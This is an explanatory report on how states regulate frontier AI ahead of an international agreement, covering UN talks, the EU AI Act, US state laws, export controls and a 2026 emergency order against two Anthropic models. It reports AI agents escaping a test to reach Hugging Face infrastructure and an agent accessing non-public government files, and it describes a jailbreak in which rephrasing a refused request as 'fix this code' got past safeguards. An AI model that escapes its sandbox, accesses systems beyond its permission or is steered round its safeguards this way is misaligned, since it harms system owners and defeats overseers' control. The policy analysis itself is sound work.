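# National rules on frontier AI before an international agreement: safeguard clauses, legitimacy and effects on other states

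## What does acting ahead of an international agreement mean, and how far have the talks come?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and people in nearly every country use them. Governments discuss common rules for these models at the United Nations (UN) and in smaller groups, but as of December 2026 no worldwide agreement limits what a developer may train or release. Some governments have made their own rules without waiting for one. Their rules raise questions about whether a state may act first, how far it may go and how its rules affect other countries. States have faced these questions before, over genetically modified crops, personal data, aircraft and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and much of the evidence comes from those cases.

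*Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, published by Biometric Update, reports that two incidents in 2026 made the matter more urgent. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health-statistics portal, though a later review found that it had reached no sensitive personal data. Both systems were still in testing and had no customers.

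### Four kinds of unilateral measure

A unilateral measure is a rule or order that one jurisdiction adopts on its own authority while a wider body is still deliberating or has declined to act. The jurisdiction may be a country, a state or province such as California, or the European Union (EU). The term is neutral about whether the measure is lawful or wise.

Duties on domestic developers are the most direct kind of national rule. A government can order a company on its territory to test a model, report accidents or protect its files from theft, as California now does in part. These duties can apply during development, before anyone outside the company uses the model, but they do not cover developers abroad.

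A state with no frontier developer of its own can set conditions for access to its market instead. A foreign company can then train its model anywhere, but must meet the state's requirements before selling to customers there. The EU's AI Act largely works this way for the most capable models, since most of their developers are foreign. The weakness of this approach is that a condition that applies only at the point of sale can come too late, as it would have in both of the 2026 incidents.

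A state can also limit what foreigners may obtain from the country, whether chips, a model's files or access to a model over the internet. It usually does this through export controls.

An emergency order restricts or stops a model at once, with review afterwards. It is defined by its speed, so it can also belong to one of the other kinds. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, the US Commerce Secretary placed export controls on two new models from the developer Anthropic in June 2026 and ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Dutch members of parliament asked whether Europeans had lost access solely through a domestic American decision, with no say and no appeal. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary who answered for the Dutch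 government, replied that they had, and added that all users had lost access.

### Two settings: no common rule, or a common rule already

The UN has no common rule on frontier models, so a state that regulates them does not breach any UN rule on AI. Its other commitments, especially in trade agreements, may still restrict it, and other governments may complain that it is prejudging a negotiation.

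EU member states start from a different position because the EU is supranational, meaning that its law binds them directly and can displace their own. The AI Act already places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models. A member state that wants stricter or earlier duties can adopt them only where EU law allows. Where the EU has regulated a matter completely, which lawyers call full harmonisation, member states may not add stricter rules unless the legislation permits it.

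The EU is the wider body whose decisions its member states must respect, but it is only one jurisdiction among many at the UN, where its AI Act counts as a unilateral measure.

Negotiators of common rules usually expect that some party will want to depart from them, so they include provisions for it. A *safeguard clause* lets a party take its own temporary protective measure, usually subject to notice and review. For example, if inspectors in one EU country find that a toy with the proper safety marking has a part on which a child could choke, they can take it off the shelves. They must then inform the other members and the European Commission, the EU's executive, which reviews the case. An *exception clause* permits measures for certain purposes even if they would otherwise breach the treaty. A country that has promised to admit foreign goods may still turn away building materials that contain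 asbestos, because trade treaties make an exception for protecting health.

A *stricter-measures clause* lets parties go beyond the agreement's minimum rules. For example, EU law guarantees workers four weeks of paid leave, and Austria grants five. A *withdrawal clause* lets a party leave the agreement, often after giving notice and stating its reasons. The United Kingdom left the EU under such a clause, almost three years after giving notice.

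### The Council of Europe's treaty

How much room a state needs to act on its own depends partly on how soon common rules will arrive. International law binds states mainly through treaties they ratify, and negotiators have finished one on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. The Council's members worked on the text for two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. States outside Europe may join. The parties undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is a much broader and looser aim than control of frontier models.

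According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification cannot count as one of the required three. In mid-2026 the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed no date of entry into force for the EU, and of the signatories it lists from Albania to Liechtenstein, only the EU had ratified.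 If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, but only for the parties that had ratified it.

### The United Nations

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, and the two AI bodies it has set up cannot make rules.

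The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and report once a year on existing research. The UN General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the panel and its sister body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. This was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance, as the EU's delegate noted in the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and its next session is in May 2027.

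Governments are divided even over support for these bodies. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian report, gives 42. Brazil, India and China voted in favour. The draft covers only non-military uses, and the full Assembly is due to vote on it in December.

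Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process before the real discussion there had begun. These governments want international oversight of AI, so the result does not show that support for the panel has collapsed since the 117 votes of February. They still could not agree with the majority on a non-binding resolution.

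On 15 December the General Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI. According to Biometric Update, it is meant to build political support before the May session of the Dialogue, so it cannot produce binding rules.

The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose duties on all states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. On 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The White House science adviser warned at the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. China's delegation called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Both countries hold a veto. The Council has the legal power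 to act immediately, but there is no date by which it can be expected to do so.

### Proposals for something stronger

On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement, and press reports differ on how many countries signed it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories: 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and the president of the European Commission. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among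 them.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. None of this is binding, and the signatories name no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

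Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Like the UN's climate convention, this would be a broad treaty that lays down principles and sets up institutions, leaving the detail for later. He put the idea cautiously, telling the General Assembly that states "must explore all options", including this one (quoted in Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, has since taken the idea further. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration calling for a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations.

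A convention of this kind would bind its parties, but negotiations have not begun. The Council of Europe's AI treaty gives a rough idea of how long the process could take. It took two years to draft and had still not entered into force 21 months after it opened for signature. If UN talks opened in early 2027 and followed the same timetable, the convention would bind its first parties in late 2030 at the earliest, and specific limits on frontier models might come later still.

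At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year, The Brussels Times reported. He cannot oblige them to, and he leaves office at the end of December. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. However, G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, which are not binding.

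### Arrangements among the leading powers

In his September speech to the General Assembly, President Trump ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" to govern AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His government has still made smaller arrangements, including one with China that the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal on AI incidents. According to Axios, Washington announced the deal on 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, and described it as a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November. The United States and China could agree on binding rules for each other at any time, and they matter more than any other states because most frontier developers work there. But the incident channel does not oblige either government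 to restrain a developer.

In the autumn the United States also signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries. According to an editorial in The National, an Emirati newspaper, the signatories commit to protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains for AI. These commitments are mostly about guarding the technology and contain little on what it may do. The editorial describes turning such commitments into "coherent rules" as work still to come and gives no date for it.

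### Autonomous weapons as a measure of pace

The UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have run for much longer than any of these. In November 2026 governments met in Geneva for a week under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed to begin negotiating a set of rules, but their proposal failed. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, counted this as the 14th year of talk.

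The talks under the weapons convention are probably too gloomy a guide to what will happen with frontier models. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block any decision, and campaigners blame Russia and the United States for doing so. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can open treaty negotiations by majority vote. But a majority cannot make the United States or China ratify the result, and a treaty without them would leave out most of the developers it was meant to govern.

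Matthias Spielkamp, a critic of the September statement who directs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He said the EU and the American government could hold the leading developers to account today by enforcing existing European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. His argument depends on how much of a frontier developer's work one government can regulate.

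## What can one state control, and what have states already regulated?

A government can enforce a rule only against people, companies or equipment within its reach. It can regulate a frontier model at five points: the company that develops the model, the data centres that run it, the chips inside them, the market where the company sells it, and the people and firms that use it. The United States has a strong position at all five, but its federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. Most binding rules come from individual American states, the EU and Asia.

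Many of these laws apply to models based on the amount of computation used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The count is only a rough proxy for capability, but a company can estimate it before training starts.

| Law | Which models | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | On the EU market; presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
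| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations; developers with revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Affecting the Korean market or users; safety duties from 10²⁶ operations | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
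| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Offered to the public in China; no computation threshold | 15 August 2023 | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### The developer's seat

The state where a developer has its offices and staff can act earliest, while a model is still in training, and it can reach the company's executives and assets if the company refuses to comply. Nearly all frontier models come from developers based in the United States or China, but neither state has this power over the other's companies. A government loses much of its control even over a domestic developer's model once the developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then has no control over the model either.

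California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must publish another report when they release a new model, but the law doesn't let officials block the release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers models before customers have access to them.

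Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The narrow definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July, which injured nobody, would probably count only if it met the deception test.

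New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois has approved a third law, SB 315, which goes further by requiring outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York put the same requirement into their bills and then removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains such a duty. According to CSIS, the bills that became law were the ones that resembled what the companies already did. These laws make a company's promises public and penalise it for breaking them, but let it decide how much risk is acceptable.

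The federal government also opposes these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) notes that his order does not itself invalidate any of them. Such pressure can weaken state laws even before a court rules. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, when no court had yet ruled on suits from the Justice Department and the developer xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

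Only Congress could settle the matter by statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 for models above 10²⁶ operations, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors announced a rewrite in November that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal rules. In EU terms, the bill has moved from full harmonisation towards minimum rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which probably helps the newer version, but President Trump could still veto it.

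### The federal arrangement and the White House accord

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the main federal measure on frontier models. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision is based on a classified assessment of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems, so the ability to design pathogens would not bring a model within the order. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

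Outsiders know little about how this works. Officials completed the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether a participating developer could share its model with other governments.

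Lawyers disagree about whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Conner nevertheless calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) argues that it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

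The critics can point to the export-control order against Anthropic, which came ten days after the executive order. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the Commerce Department sent it as an unpublished letter and that nothing about it appeared in the official gazette. But the order does not prove that developers must take part, because the department was reacting to reports that users could get round the model's safeguards, not punishing a refusal to share a model.

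The order's wording allows both readings. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. A developer that declines to share a model breaks no rule, but it has to consider that the same government can cut off the developer's foreign customers within hours.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, has even less legal force. Six companies signed the one-page document: SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With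 No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board review by then.

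The accord could still gain some legal weight indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and it is already investigating several AI developers. If a company falsely announced that it had these controls, the commission could treat the announcement as deceptive, though this would not set a safety standard.

### Data centres and chips

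Training and running a frontier model both require large data centres, which are hard to hide and need permits and electricity. A state can inspect a data centre on its territory, tax it or refuse it power. It is much harder for the state to know what the machines are doing, because the operator often rents them out and may not know what a customer is computing. A developer can also move the work to a data centre abroad.

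Few rules use control over computing power to govern models. SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. In November, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such limits can slow the growth of computing power in one place without changing how a developer tests a model.

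A few states can use their role in the chip supply chain to influence developers they could not otherwise reach. Nvidia in the United States designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The government in each of these places can require export licences. The United States does so for advanced chips, and the Netherlands has done so for some of ASML's machines since September 2023.

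Export controls on chips are slow and imprecise. They reduce how much a foreign developer can train in future, but have no effect on chips it already owns or models it has finished. Smuggling weakens them further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a large Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Some members of Congress want stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

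### The home market

The EU has set the most extensive conditions for access to its market. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

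The EU's computation threshold is a tenth of California's, and the European Commission can also bring models below it under the rules. CSIS concludes that no American state law yet covers as many models, risks or kinds of harm as the EU's rules do.

These duties apply only when a provider places a model "on the market", which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still at the research or prototype stage. Its preamble adds that the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The approach comes from EU product-safety law, which mainly covers goods on sale.

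The exclusion has limits. A provider that plans an EU release must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. The preamble also states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, but a preamble can only guide a court's reading of a law, not create duties that the articles leave out. If a developer keeps a model in its California laboratory and never offers it in Europe, the Commission has little basis for demanding anything.

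South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects its market or users. Providers must tell people in advance that a service uses generative AI. For the largest models, they must also identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for dealing with safety incidents. Large foreign companies, such as those with a million Korean users a day, must have a representative in the country. The maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the law relies heavily on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

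China's rules apply to services offered to the public inside the country. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice this covers public chatbots, and the assessment is largely about banned content. If a foreign service does not comply, the regulator can have it blocked. The rules do not apply when Chinese developers build and test models without offering them to the public in China.

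Market rules fail when people can get a product without a seller in the country. Anyone can download the leading Chinese models and run them on their own machines. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, according to the National Law Review. The EU can still impose duties on a company that publishes such a model for European use, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

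### The user

Every state has authority over the people and firms in its territory, including those that run a downloaded model. It can punish someone who uses AI to break into a computer, and Executive Order 14409 directs the US attorney general to prioritize such prosecutions. It can also bar a hospital or bank from using a model that has not passed a test.

Regulators can also require the likely targets of AI-driven attacks to prepare for them. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against such attacks. This works whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or a stolen copy. However, it does not make the model safer, and private use at home is hard to detect.

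### A model trained in the United States, served from Ireland and used in Seoul

Suppose a large Californian company trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, runs it on rented servers in Ireland and sells access to customers in Seoul. California can require the company to publish a safety plan, report on the new model and report incidents, wherever its customers are. New York can make similar demands from January if the company also operates there. The federal government can ask to examine the model before release, but the company may decline under the executive order. The Commerce Department could also require an export licence before anyone in Seoul used the model, as its June letter did for foreign users of Anthropic's.

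In Ireland, the result depends on who the customers are. If the company sells only to Koreans, it is probably not placing the model on the EU market, because it does not supply the model for use there, even though the servers are in Europe. The Commission could then not demand the documents that the AI Act requires. Once the company offers the model to customers in the EU, the Commission can demand them. The Commission, rather than an Irish regulator, supervises the company for these duties.

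Ireland's Data Protection Commission has some authority in either case. EU data-protection law covers a company established in the EU even when the people whose data it handles live elsewhere. The commission can therefore require the Irish server operator to show that it keeps Korean users' conversations secure, but that law gives it no power to ask whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

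South Korea's science ministry can require the company to inform users, show how it manages the model's risks and, if it is large enough, appoint a representative. The ministry can also investigate a suspected breach and order the company to correct it. But it cannot send inspectors to the Irish servers or the Californian laboratory on its own authority. If the model caused harm during training, before the service opened in Seoul, the Korean law would give the ministry very little power to act.

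### What a state without a frontier developer can do

Most states are in South Korea's position or a weaker one. Their main option is to set conditions for selling to their residents, and how well this works depends on the size of the market. A developer has good reason to comply with the EU's rules but might leave a country of five million people that asked for a special test. A small state can lower that risk by asking for documents the developer already prepares for California or the Commission, since sending them again takes little extra work.

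Governments also buy AI services, and a ministry can use the contract to require testing, incident reports and a right to audit without passing any law. Several small states could agree on the same terms and buy together, which would give them more bargaining power than each has alone.

A few states have no frontier developer but control something that developers need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chip-making machines. This control gives them a lot of power but is poorly suited to safety rules, because the Dutch government deals with the buyers of the machines, who are several steps removed from anyone who trains a model.

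A state that worries about losing access can host an open-weight model itself, so that no foreign government can switch the service off. US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model from about six months earlier, according to the National Law Review. But the state would have to do its own safety testing and would have no provider to call on when something went wrong.

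None of these options lets a state examine a foreign model during development. To do that, the state needs the developer's consent or help from the developer's home government.

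## How do emergency orders against a frontier model work?

An emergency order can take effect within hours if the model runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. The US government issued such an order against Anthropic in June 2026. This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

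### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and refused many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including US residents and its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older ones available.

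The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only after it refused. According to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details. If Sacks is right, the company had a brief chance to avoid the order, but neither version includes a hearing.

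### The evidence

The letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had presented their evidence to the company only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the technique Rostoum describes, the researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, planted more flaws and asked Fable to look for security problems. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code", which got past the safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

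Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic checked this by giving other models the same tasks. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had been shown the research privately by Anthropic, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity because defenders look for flaws and fix them every day.

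These findings come from the company that wanted the order lifted and from an expert it had chosen. The government has published less. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic states that CAISI has since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the findings of the government's own testers weaken the case for the order.

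### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company in private that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department doesn't have to consult the public first. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, do not have to approve these letters.

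The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The order reached well beyond those countries and also excluded Canadians and the Dutch.

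Using a model over the internet may also not be an export, since the user receives only answers while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The department could argue that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, doubts that this argument would succeed. Engineers can similarly reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover finished programs.

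Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers could fit that definition if they help someone build cyberattack tools. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. A short order can easily end before a court rules on it, and the department can still use the same reasoning against the next model.

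### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. For the next four days, Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was in limited use while the public version remained unavailable.

Anthropic meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls after a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

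Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. It is unclear whether officials had made any of this a condition. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models. His remark supports the critics who call that process a licensing system in disguise.

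### Users and governments abroad

The order made no exception for allies. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British users lost access to the model like everyone else. The Dutch government had no way to contest the order, as its answer to parliament showed.

The suspension also affected people who had never chosen Fable 5, because some businesses had built it into their own software. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that sent requests to the two models, including tools that switch automatically to the newest version, and to prepare a replacement.

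Competitors used the episode in their advertising. The Japanese developer Sakana offered a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reports, and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to consider open-weight models that they could control themselves. These are sales pitches and do not show how many customers left. Rostoum sees a risk if they do leave, because many Chinese models have weaker safeguards than Fable 5 and American export controls cannot reach them.

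### California's proposed shutdown power

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger safety laws, including a way to shut models down. The shutdown idea came from SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies worked with four outside experts, and Newsom presented the resulting proposal on 18 November. California has no power to shut models down today, and the legislature would have to create it.

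Under the proposal, a developer would need procedures, agreed in advance with its cloud providers, for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, independent specialists would test these procedures regularly, partly to make sure that a model could not resist being switched off or copy parts of itself to other servers. The developer would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, so officials would learn of a problem while they could still act on it.

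If a model became dangerous, the company would have to contain it, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could then order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, which might mean disabling a model's agents but leaving its chat service running.

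The order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction against it. Officials would lift it once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and use what it learned to update its safety guidance.

The state could stop a training run, so its power would cover models that no customer had yet used. The agencies concede that this power would do little about copies already running on other people's servers.

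Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Justice Department could challenge any resulting law in court.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not created a general power to shut a model down. The Remote Access Security Act would give orders like the one in June a stronger legal basis, because it would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in the summer. It deals more with the scope of export controls than with when an emergency justifies using them.

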